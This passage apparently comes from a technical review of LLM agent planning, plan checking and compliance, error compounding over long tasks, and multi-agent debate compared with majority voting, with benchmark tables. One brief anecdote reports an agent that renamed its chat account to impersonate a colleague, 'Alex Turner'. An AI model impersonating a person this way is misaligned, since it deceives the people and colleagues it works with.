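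To find out what caused the improvement, Patel and colleagues resumed 223 of Qwen's failed attempts from just before the first edit. Qwen recovered 4.0 percent of them with no plan, 5.4 percent with its own plan, 13.9 percent with a plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash and 35.4 percent with one from GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement therefore came mostly from the stronger model's ideas about the repair. The baselines did not include GPT-5.6 Sol doing the whole job alone, so the experiment can't show whether dividing the work is better than that.

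Plans from a weak model can increase failures. Patel and colleagues also resumed 178 attempts that had originally succeeded. Ten failed when Qwen continued without a plan, and ten failed with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, but 26 failed with plans from Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a smaller reasoning model. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a study of 16,991 coding-agent runs in which Liu and colleagues similarly found that suitable plans helped but poor ones did worse than no plan.

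*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) tested which parts of a plan matter. One model planned the solution to a maths problem, and a diffusion language model, which refines many positions of a text together, carried it out. Random text in place of the plan improved accuracy by 2.6 points, a plan with its words shuffled by 4.4, and an intact plan by 11.3. Changing the numbers in the plan lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, while a plausible but wrong strategy lowered it by 16.3. A model carrying out a plan may therefore correct the plan's arithmetic but still follow a wrong strategy.

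### How often to plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat each new plan as a purchase. An agent should replan when

E[V(new plan) − V(current plan)] > C(tokens) + C(latency) + C(noise)

V is the reward the agent can expect from following a plan, and E averages over the new plans it might write. The costs are the extra tokens, the delay, and the instability from changing course too often. An agent can't calculate these quantities exactly, but the inequality shows why more planning can reduce success even when tokens are free.

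Paglieri and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, over 100 runs per setting. The average score was 0.343 with no planning, 0.379 with a new plan every four steps, and 0.349 with a new plan at every step. Planning every four steps used about 20 times as many output tokens as never planning, and planning at every step used about 70 times as many. In a second environment, where the agent had to find a path through a partly hidden network, it backtracked most when it planned at every step.

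The best planning frequency depended on the model and the task. Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse in Crafter as it planned more. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the network task with frequent plans than with one or none, probably because the task was easy for it. In Crafter, some of Gemini's losses came from confusing the tags around a plan with tags it had learned to use for its reasoning. A developer could easily mistake this formatting fault for a failure of planning.

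Telling a model to plan only when necessary did not work reliably, since models tended to plan either always or never. Training a model to choose when to plan worked better. Paglieri and colleagues first trained the 8B model on examples that mixed planning with direct action, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The resulting model scored 0.387 when it could choose when to plan, while a version trained the same way without plans scored 0.298. Without the initial examples, a model free to plan scored 0.210 and one that never planned scored 0.274.

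For code repair, one well-timed plan may be enough. Qwen typically made its first edit 60 percent of the way through an attempt, after reading files and running tests. Patel and colleagues directly compared plans made at different points in 161 failed attempts. A plan based on the record up to about the time of the first edit recovered 34.8 percent of them, compared with 26.7 percent for a plan made after the first fifth of the attempt and 31.1 percent for one made after nine-tenths. None of these differences was statistically significant. A rival system that repeatedly reviewed the agent's work solved 67.6 percent of all 500 tasks, against 65.0 percent with the single plan. That difference was not significant either, and the reviews cost nearly nine times as much.

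Delay matters more when the environment keeps changing while a model thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) combined an agent that reacts immediately with a slower one that plans, and this improved performance at every level of time pressure.

### Matching the plan to the task

A fixed plan suits tasks where the agent has all the information at the start, actions have predictable effects, and wrong actions are hard to undo. Moving patients between hospital beds under known rules is one example. A developer can also check the entire plan before the agent acts, which is impossible if the agent decides one action at a time.

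If later steps depend on what the agent discovers, as they do in debugging and much web research, an early plan is partly guesswork. It makes more sense to let a ReAct agent investigate first, write a plan from what it finds, and revise the plan when a result contradicts it. A less detailed plan tends to need less revision. Paglieri and colleagues give the example of chess, where a general aim such as controlling the centre stays useful for longer than an exact sequence of moves.

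Hierarchical planning is worth testing on long tasks with separable parts. Running several candidate plans requires an environment that the agent can reset, because actions such as sending a payment can't be repeated just to compare results. It also requires a reliable way to choose the best plan, and it should outperform simple retries that use the same amount of compute.

For short tasks, precise movements and problems that the model already handles well, it is better to start without an explicit plan. The same applies to reasoning models until a paired test on the developer's own tasks shows that planning helps. Paying for a separate planner makes most sense when it is clearly stronger than the executor but too expensive to run for the whole task.

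## Checking a plan and getting it followed

A planned task can fail because the plan is invalid, because a valid plan suits the task badly, or because the agent departs from a good plan. Suppose an agent in a simulated house has to heat a tomato. An invalid plan might tell it to put the tomato in the microwave before picking it up. The environment then rejects an action, or accepts every action but the goal is not met. A fixed plan that starts at the fridge is valid if the tomato is there, but it suits the task badly if nobody knows where the tomato is. The agent then carries out the steps in order even when an early result, such as an empty fridge, contradicts the plan. When an agent departs from a good plan, the record of its actions lacks some of the planned steps or has them in the wrong order.

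An agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan, for example when it finds the fridge empty and checks the countertop instead. An evaluator therefore has to judge the plan and the execution separately.

### Testing a plan against formal rules

A program can check a plan if someone has written the rules of the task in a formal language, usually PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). The rules state what each action requires and what it changes. The checker starts from the initial state and applies the actions one by one. The plan is valid if each action's requirements are met when it is applied and the final state meets the goal. VAL, the checker that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used, also reports the first step that fails and which requirement was not met.

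In one study's tests of complete plans, 46 to 64 percent of the plans for solvable tasks contained a forbidden action, depending on the prompting method. These plans made up 89 percent of the failures. Far fewer plans obeyed the rules but missed the goal.

Those older models did not reason before answering. Early results on PlanBench, a benchmark of small planning problems, were also poor. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 at stacking blocks but still failed when the same problems used unfamiliar names for objects and actions. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary block problems and 52.8 percent of the renamed ones. Fast Downward, a classical planning program, solved all 600 of the renamed problems in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*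 (2024).

At least one frontier model has since caught up with classical planners. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compared models and planners on 360 new tasks from eight domains. Some of the block-stacking tasks had hundreds of blocks, while PlanBench's have at most five. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the best classical planner 234 and GPT-5 205. When all names were replaced with random strings, Gemini still solved 231, but GPT-5 dropped to 152.

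Checking is still worthwhile, because Gemini produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. Its score ranged from 45 out of 45 in one domain to 15 out of 45 in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A valid plan can also be longer than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but note that classical planners keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also treats plan quality separately from validity.

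*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed combining a language model with outside checkers. The model suggests a plan, the checkers test it, and the model uses their objections to try again. A plan that passes is correct under the formal rules, even if the model that wrote it is unreliable. But it can still fail in practice if the rules leave out something that matters in the real environment.

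A second call to the same model is a poor substitute for an outside checker. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added a critic that reviewed each action before the agent took it. The critic was the same model as the agent, had the same history and could not inspect the environment. Forbidden actions ended 66 percent of attempts with the critic and 67 percent without it. Attempts that ran out of turns rose from 0.6 to 15 percent with the critic, because every rejected proposal used up a turn.

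Many tasks have no formal rules to check a plan against. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) reports that a model judge can catch most faulty steps in household plans using criticism in ordinary language. But a judge's overall rating of a plan may be a poor predictor of whether it will work. Oota and colleagues had a model score household plans from 0 to 3, and the scores barely correlated with success (at most 0.18). DeepSeek's revised plans scored higher on average than its sets of candidate plans (2.84 versus 2.53) but solved fewer tasks (64 percent versus 91 percent).

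### How closely agents keep to a declared plan

Oota and colleagues' main aim was to find out whether agents carry out the plans they declare. They compared three conditions:

- **No plan:** a plain ReAct agent.
- **Plan in the prompt:** the model picks a form of planning and writes a plan, which the same ReAct agent receives as text.
- **Enforced plan:** the model picks a form, and software built for that form controls which step the agent works on next.

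The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tests covered 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, 1,341 web tasks in Mind2Web and 204 in WebArena, mostly with three runs per setting.

For the second condition, a rule-based program checked whether the agent followed its plan. The program matched each declared step to an action by purpose and target. A trajectory passed only if every step that could be scored had a match in the declared order, though the agent could take other actions in between. The table gives the percentage of trajectories that passed, from the lowest of the three models to the highest.

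| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 |

The study's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for how often agents kept to their plans across three benchmarks. The range omits WebArena, where they did so more often, and Gemma's 12 percent on SWE-bench, the lowest figure. Oota and colleagues attribute the WebArena result to short plans, but their table shows plans of about five to seven steps there, no shorter than elsewhere.

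Longer plans pass less often partly because one missing step fails the entire plan. If every step had an 80 percent chance of a match, about 37 percent of plans with four or five steps would pass, and about 23 percent of those with six or seven. The pass rate for DeepSeek's household plans fell from 37 to 21 percent, close to that prediction. Gemma's fell from 50 to 5 percent, a larger drop than a constant match rate per step would produce.

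The percentages are also uncertain because people disagree about what counts as keeping to a plan. Two annotators judged 100 household trajectories and agreed on 71, for a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The program's kappa with each annotator was about as low, at 0.31 and 0.34.

### What enforcement gains

Enforcing the plan raised the success rate much more than putting it in the prompt did. The last column shows the best single form of planning for each model, chosen after the results were known. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

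| Benchmark and model | Plan in the prompt | Enforced, model's choice of form | Enforced, best single form |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 54.0 | 66.7 | 79.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 15.3 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 22.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma | 12.6 | 25.7 | 29.0 |

The models chose forms poorly. To test whether their choices fitted individual tasks at all, Oota and colleagues shuffled the choices among the tasks. The real choices did between 2.5 points worse and 0.9 points better than the shuffled ones, and no difference was significant. The models seem to have favoured certain forms whatever the task. Letting DeepSeek think before choosing lowered its score on the household tasks from 72.1 to 65.6 percent, but adding eight worked examples raised it to 81.2 percent.

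It is less clear that the gains came from following the plan. The software hands out steps in the declared order, so the study counts the structure as kept and does not run its order check on these trajectories. But most of the executor prompts printed for these forms call the step "a HINT, not a rigid script" and tell the agent to ignore it if the task needs something else. On SWE-bench, hierarchical plans worked best for DeepSeek, even though the agent completed only about two of their roughly 14 steps. Working on one small piece at a time may have helped more than completing the plan. The extra computation may have too, since hierarchies generally used more tokens than the simpler forms.

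Extra attempts may also explain part of the gain from trying several candidate plans, which took 3.35 attempts per task on average. As a control, Oota and colleagues ran the ReAct agent three times without a plan and had the same judge model choose among the results.

| Benchmark and model | One ReAct run | Judge's pick of three runs | At least one of three succeeds | Several candidate plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
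| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0 | 52.6 | 60.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 45.5 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 58.0 |
| WebArena, Qwen | 33.2 | 38.6 | 54.8 | 57.7 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38.4 | 41.0 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 17.9 | 30.4 | 38.1 | 29.6 |

On SWE-bench, extra attempts account for the whole gain. On household tasks with DeepSeek, they account for about 9 points of the 48-point gain, and even with a perfect judge choosing among them, three plain runs would not come close to the score with candidate plans. On WebArena, the plans added 13 to 19 points, but the agent tried nearly four candidates per task against three plain runs. Because the control matches the number of attempts only roughly and does not match tokens, it can't show how much the plans would add if both were equal.

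### Instructed plans in coding agents

Coding agents often receive a plan in their instructions. SWE-agent, a widely studied example, has a standard plan with four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 SWE-agent runs with four models and eight versions of the instructions. They scored each run on three measures:

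- **Coverage:** the share of the planned phases that occur at least once.
- **Order:** the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Fidelity:** the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, which penalises extra phases.

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits covers two of the four phases, so coverage and order are both 0.5. It adds no extra phases, so fidelity is 1 and compliance is 0.63. The compliance score gives partial credit, unlike the all-or-nothing check on declared plans.

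Two of the models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, followed the plan significantly more closely in successful runs than in failed ones. GPT-5 mini followed it less closely in successful runs, though not significantly so, because it skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. A correlation between compliance and success can therefore be misleading when difficulty affects both.

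Changing the instructions gives better evidence. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan. Removing just one phase could do more harm than removing the whole plan, partly because of formatting errors. Without the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed tool calls in 349 of 497 tasks. Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved every model's success rate.

Following the plan sometimes caused the failure. Without the plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had missed when given the plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, the agent had followed the instruction to reproduce the bug, written a faulty test and then kept patching the code to make that test pass. The difference was consistent over repeated runs for only 4 to 16 of these bugs per model.

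Reminders leave the agent free to ignore the plan. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a stricter system from the same group. A rule-based monitor checks each action before the agent takes it. The monitor blocks repeated loops and actions that skip a phase, such as submitting an untested patch. After blocking an action, it gives the agent either a stock message or a stronger model's advice on the next step. If the agent spends a long time in one phase, the monitor gives advice without blocking anything.

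The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed in the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent alone | 21.8 | 13.2 | 52.5 |
| New plan from a stronger model, then a rerun | 18.8 | 18.2 | 50.4 |
| Monitor with stock messages | 25.0 | 18.9 | 54.2 |
| Advice from a stronger model every five steps | 28.8 | 26.1 | 54.5 |
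| LivePlan | 34.1 | 28.4 | 58.0 |

The monitor alone added 2 to 6 points, and custom advice from the stronger model added another 4 to 9. Rewriting the whole plan lowered success for two of the three models. In one case, the new plan sent the agent to a file that did not exist, and the agent failed on a bug it had fixed before.

With DeepSeek, LivePlan tripled the average cost per bug from 5 to 15 cents, and SWE-agent did not get extra attempts to match that spending. With MiniMax, the cost stayed at 24 cents, so higher spending does not explain that gain.

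### How errors add up over many steps

The case for checking during a task, and not only at the end, is that the chance of failure grows with each unchecked step. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p and no failure is repaired, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. For ten steps at 95 percent each, that is about 60 percent.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to relate accuracy per step to the length of task that a model can complete. Solving pᴴ = s for a chosen success rate s gives

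H = ln s / ln p

A task has an even chance of success at about 14 steps if each step is 95 percent accurate, 69 steps at 99 percent and 690 at 99.9 percent. Small improvements in per-step accuracy therefore allow much longer tasks.

A check after each step raises the accuracy per step. Suppose that the check rejects a wrong step with probability d and a right step with probability f. The agent undoes a rejected step and tries once more with the same accuracy p. The new accuracy per step is

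p′ = p + p(1 − p)(d − f)

With a perfect check (d = 1, f = 0), the accuracy of each step rises from 95 to 99.75 percent, and all ten steps succeed 97.5 percent of the time. If the check catches only half of the errors and raises no false alarms, all ten succeed 77 percent of the time, and if it also rejects a tenth of the right steps, this falls to 73 percent. A check helps only if it rejects wrong steps more often than right ones (d > f), which is why new evidence from a test or a rule checker is more useful than another reading of the same history.

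A perfect check at the end of the task, followed by one full rerun if needed, would give a success rate of 84 percent. It would repeat four steps on average, whereas checking after each step would repeat only half a step.

To have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, a model must average fewer than one error per million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reached that length by splitting the work into the smallest possible steps, which the researchers defined in advance. Splitting and repetition do not help if the model consistently gets a particular step wrong. *LEAD* (2026) found that one such step makes success practically impossible, even with a majority vote.

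*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that measured success is sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the formula predicts. Agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, which the formula leaves out, but an uncorrected mistake can make later steps more likely to fail.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

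They also had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first error typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, yet no response removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover, but it does show that detecting an error is not enough unless the scaffold makes the agent respond.

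Undoing a step is also harder than the formula assumes. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent also does not reverse its effects on other systems, and the restored agent may repeat a payment that has already gone through. Actions like these have to be checked before the agent takes them.

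## Running a debate and comparing it with a vote

In the planning tests, a critic that was another call to the same model with the same history barely reduced the number of forbidden actions. A debate also uses more model calls, but it gives each instance the other instances' reasoning, so it might do better than a vote on the first answers.

### The standard protocol

Many studies start from the procedure of Du and colleagues, in which N model instances first answer separately. In each later round, all the instances revise at the same time, and each one's prompt includes its own last answer and the others'. The program returns the most common answer after the last round.

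A debate among N instances with T exchanges needs N(T + 1) model calls, so five instances and two exchanges need 15. Papers differ on whether the initial independent answers count as a round. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* and *MADIAVE* count them, so a three-round debate has two exchanges. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) counts only the exchanges, so its three-round debate has three. Comparing published results by number of exchanges avoids this inconsistency.

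Studies also differ in which answers each instance receives. In a fully connected debate, every instance receives all the others' answers, so with five instances a program has to paste 20 answers into prompts at each exchange. In a sparse debate, each instance receives only some of the others' answers. If the five form a ring and each receives its two neighbours' answers, the program pastes only ten. In a central debate, one instance reads all the answers and writes the updated response, which saves tokens but makes the result depend on that instance. Some protocols also have the instances answer in turn, or pass on a summary instead of the full answers.

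Debates also differ in the wording of the revision prompt. Choi and colleagues present the other agents' answers as "additional advice" to use carefully. *The Cost of Consensus* gives each agent its peers' answers, confidence scores from 0 to 100 and rationales, with a warning that the peers "may be wrong".

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) compares protocols by how often agents refer to each other's claims, how varied their vocabulary is, and how far their forecasts converge. These metrics do not measure accuracy, since agents can converge on a wrong answer.

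### The first results, from 2023

Du and colleagues reported that debate among copies of GPT-3.5 did better than a single answer at arithmetic, factual questions and writing biographies. They also reported that debate did better than a majority vote. In the same year, Liang and colleagues published *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, in which agents argue against each other and a judge model manages the debate. They reported gains over single-model methods on a translation task and on arithmetic puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong.

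Adversarial debate has done less well in later tests. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that collaborative debate beat a single agent on most of its datasets, while the adversarial method Div-MAD often did worse than a single agent.

Debate's early advantage over voting may partly reflect how researchers extracted the answers. Choi and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on 300 GSM8K problems and scored it in two ways. One used the extraction rule from Du and colleagues' study, and the other relied on an instruction to put the final answer in curly brackets at the end of the reply. The table gives accuracy in percent.

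| Method | Earlier extraction rule | Answer in curly brackets |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 66.2 | 87.1 |
| Five copies debating, two exchanges | 75.3 | 88.7 |
| Majority vote over five answers | 67.0 | 94.0 |

Debate beat the vote by 8.3 points under the earlier rule but lost by 5.3 points with the clearer format, so its lead probably came from cleaner formatting after revision. This test used a different model from the original experiments, so it can't show how much of the 2023 gains came from extraction errors.

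### Why voting improves accuracy

Suppose that a question has two options and that each of five independent answers has a 60 percent chance of being right. The chance that at least three are right is

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five correct answers. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60 to 68 percent without any discussion. If the five answers were perfectly correlated, all correct or all wrong together, the vote would be correct only 60 percent of the time.

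Answers from one model usually fall somewhere between these cases, because the same questions are hard for every copy. Suppose each answer has a 90 percent chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30 percent chance on the other half. A single answer is still right 60 percent of the time. A vote among five answers is right on 99 percent of the easier half but only 16 percent of the harder half, or about 58 percent overall, which is slightly worse than a single answer.

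When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong ones are scattered. Choi and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let K be the number of possible answers and Δ the gap in probability between the right answer and its closest rival. If the right answer is the most likely one and N > K/Δ², then

P(vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp[−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²]

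The bound approaches 1 as N grows, however small the gap, but it is too loose for deciding how many answers to sample. With two options at 60 and 40 percent, it applies only above 50 answers, and at 200 answers it guarantees 63 percent accuracy, while the true figure is above 99 percent.

### Five copies on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues' main experiment compared a vote over five first answers with debates among five copies of the same model. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven benchmarks. Two of these, a set of 100 arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, require a number as the answer. The other five are multiple choice and cover professional medicine, formal logic, likely continuations of a text (HellaSwag), common sense (CommonsenseQA), and which of two replies people found more helpful and harmless (HH-RLHF). The table gives average accuracy in percent, with debate scores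 after two, three and five exchanges.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Fully connected debate | 73.8 / 71.1 / 70.5 | 69.3 / 67.9 / 67.6 |
| Sparse debate | 73.3 / 72.2 / 71.6 | 69.9 / 67.9 / 67.5 |
| Central debate | 65.5 / 66.1 / 66.7 | 60.9 / 60.5 / 56.7 |

The vote had the highest average for both models, although it needed only five calls, compared with 15 for a fully connected debate with two exchanges. Extra exchanges lowered the average in fully connected and sparse debates. Central debate scored below a single answer in every case.

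For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from the two benchmarks with numerical answers. The vote scored 99.0 percent on arithmetic and 94.0 percent on GSM8K, while the best debates scored 84.0 and 90.3. Across the five multiple-choice benchmarks, fully connected debate with two exchanges averaged 70.3 percent and the vote 69.1. For Llama, the vote led on multiple choice, with 66.1 percent against 64.7. Neither method was clearly more accurate on multiple-choice questions in this experiment, though the vote uses less compute.

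The two kinds of task probably differ because wrong answers are more varied in arithmetic. Qwen's single answers on arithmetic were right 81.4 percent of the time. If no two wrong answers gave the same number, two right answers out of five would be enough to win the vote, and five independent answers would include at least two right ones 99.5 percent of the time. The actual vote's accuracy was very close to that. On HellaSwag, voting raised accuracy only from 78.8 to 80.3 percent, whereas independent answers would have produced a right majority 93 percent of the time. The copies must mostly have made the same mistakes on the same questions.

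On arithmetic, debate also made the individual answers worse. The Qwen copies averaged 54.0 percent accuracy after the first exchange, compared with 81.4 percent for answers written alone. The limit of 512 tokens per reply may have contributed, since each copy had to deal with the others' calculations as well as its own. The final vote raised accuracy to 76.0 percent, which was still below that of a single answer.

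Choi and colleagues explain the overall result with a mathematical model in which an exchange leaves each copy's expected accuracy unchanged. They also tried two changes to the protocol that use the previous round's majority answer. In one, a copy keeps its answer whenever it matches the majority. In the other, a copy adopts the majority's answer 30 percent of the time. With two exchanges in a fully connected debate, both changes raised Qwen's average to about 76.3 percent, slightly below the 76.9 percent from a vote with no exchange.

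Larger models also scored about the same with debate as with a vote. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, a single answer scored 75.7 percent, the best debate 94.0 and the vote 94.3. The single-answer score is suspiciously low, since the 7B model reached 87.1. Cut-off or misread answers may have lowered it and so inflated the gain from both methods. Three copies of GPT-4 averaged 83.4 percent on four benchmarks with a vote and 83.3 percent after one round of debate.

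### Twenty-three small models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents*, published in September 2026, compared debate with voting on a wider range of models, using equal numbers of generated answers. It tested 23 open models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. The main debates used three copies of a model and two exchanges. The voting control drew its nine answers at the same range of temperatures as the debates. The table gives average accuracy in percent on 100 questions per task.

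| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Debate scored four points higher than a single answer, and voting scored slightly higher still. The difference between debate and voting was statistically significant only on CommonsenseQA, where voting scored higher. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, including prompts, and took 1.6 times as long.

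Whether debate beat a vote depended on the model. On GSM8K, debate raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 46 to 78 percent, but a vote raised it to 85 percent. For three Qwen3.5 models, debate beat the vote in eight of nine comparisons on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, but on GSM8K the vote scored below a single answer for all three. This suggests a problem with the sampled answers used in the vote as much as a benefit of debate.

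The researchers varied the number of exchanges in ten teams of three different models to find out when accuracy improved. A vote with no exchange averaged 84.6 percent. Accuracy was 87.2 percent after one exchange, 87.4 after two, 87.5 after three and 87.0 after four. On CommonsenseQA, it peaked at 81.0 percent after one exchange and fell to 78.6 after four. The weakest team rose from 61.5 to 74.2 percent with its first exchange, then lost some of that gain. Each exchange generates three more answers, so sampling three more answers without an exchange and voting might also have produced part of the initial rise. Developers still have little reason, based on these results, to run more than one exchange.

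The study also found two technical faults that could have decided the comparison. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can process at once. In long debates, the accumulated text filled the windows of five models that wrote long reasoning traces, and these models returned empty answers that counted as wrong. Debate trailed voting by 1.84 points until the researchers reran the affected tests with a larger window, which narrowed the gap to 0.06 points. The window has to fit roughly the number of agents times the number of rounds times the tokens in each reply.

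The other fault favoured debate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, debate initially led the vote by 3.2 points across the 23 models. But the software had mistakenly limited some reasoning models to 4,096 tokens instead of 40,960. Independent answers often ran out of tokens, while debaters could reach a conclusion sooner by starting from their peers' answers. With the full allowance, debate scored 54.3 percent and the vote 54.9, a difference easily explained by chance. A single answer scored 49.1.

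### A task with images

MADIAVE is the main evidence in these studies that debate is more accurate than voting. It tested multimodal models, which process images as well as text, on 1,610 products from an online shop. For each product, a model had to choose an attribute from a list, such as the shape of a necklace or the season of a decoration, using the photograph and a title that did not state the answer. GPT-4o scored 85.7 percent with one answer, 86.7 percent with a majority vote over ten answers, and 87.9 percent with two agents debating for five rounds.

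The 87.9 percent is too favourable to debate. It matches the result of picking the best round separately for each product category after seeing the scores. The study's breakdown by round gives only 86.8 percent for two agents after five rounds, but the five category scores in that row average 87.2, so one of the figures may be a misprint. Five agents debating for two rounds, which also takes ten calls, scored 86.2 percent, less than the vote. Depending on the setup and on which figure is correct, debate with ten calls scored between 0.5 points lower and 0.5 points higher than voting.

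A smaller debate with two agents and a single exchange did better. It scored 87.4 percent with four calls, 0.7 points above the ten-answer vote. That difference is about 12 products out of 1,610, and the researchers chose this setting as the best of several. The result is still promising because the debate used fewer calls than the vote.

The photographs may explain why discussion helped more here than on text questions. One run might notice a detail of the product that another missed and pass it on in its written reasoning, whereas a vote passes on only the chosen option. The researchers give the example of comparing the measurements in a product's title with its apparent size in the picture. Debate's advantage was largest for home goods, where it scored 84.3 percent after one exchange and 85.8 after two, compared with 83.2 for the vote. Attributes in this category include size, shape and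 method of attachment. For footwear, the vote did slightly better than any of the debates.

*M3MAD-Bench* offers some support for this explanation. It found that a debate method designed to bring in several perspectives helped more when the input included images, and it attributed this to the agents combining different signals. But neither study isolated the cause. A direct test would compare agents that receive each other's full reasoning with agents that receive only the chosen options. If both groups improved equally, details from the photographs would not explain the gain.

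The small gain from voting on this task may also matter, because it left more room for another method to do better. Voting over ten samples improved GPT-4o by only one point, which suggests that the model's mistakes were consistent from run to run. Consistent mistakes also limit a debate between copies of the same model, though, because both copies may start with the same wrong answer.

### Summaries, biographies and feedback

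Researchers can't take a simple vote on long texts, so they have to compare debate with something else. Choi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B summarise 30 news articles and measured how much the wording overlapped with reference summaries. The best single agent scored 27.6 on one overlap measure, and the best debater scored 26.9, 27.7 and 28.3 after one, two and three exchanges. On a second measure, debate never beat the best single agent. The sample is small, and word overlap is a poor measure of whether a summary is accurate.

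*Beyond Symmetric Agents* had models write biographies of 40 computer scientists, the kind of task on which Du and colleagues had reported gains from debate. Judge models compared each claim with a reference article. The score was the percentage of claims the article supported, excluding those it neither supported nor contradicted. Single biographies averaged 54.6 percent and debated ones 55.6 percent, while claims pooled from nine independent biographies reached 64.6 percent.

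The nine-biography figure is not quite comparable with the others, because pooling reduces the effect of a single bad draft and produces a collection of claims from nine texts rather than one readable biography. The researchers consider its comparison with debate more reliable than its comparison with a single biography, because the debate score is also pooled, from three texts. Debate scored only one point higher than a single biography.

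*Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) reports the largest human test in these studies. It covered 44 economics meta-analyses, which are papers that combine the results of many earlier studies. Each participant had written one of these papers and ranked three AI reports on it by how useful they were for improving it. A frontier model had written one report in a single pass, and two multi-agent debate systems had written the others. Havranek and Irsova had built both debate systems and expected them to win. They registered the design in advance, hid which system had written which report, and gave all the reports the same length and template.

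The authors preferred the single pass, ranking it on average 0.66 places above the report from one debate system, mad-research (95 percent interval 0.32 to 1.00), and 0.57 places above the report from the other, paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). If every author ranked all three reports without ties, the average ranks were about 1.6 for the single pass, 2.2 for paper-workshop and 2.3 for mad-research. Paper-workshop used roughly 30 times as many tokens as the single pass, so a smaller budget can't explain its lower rank.

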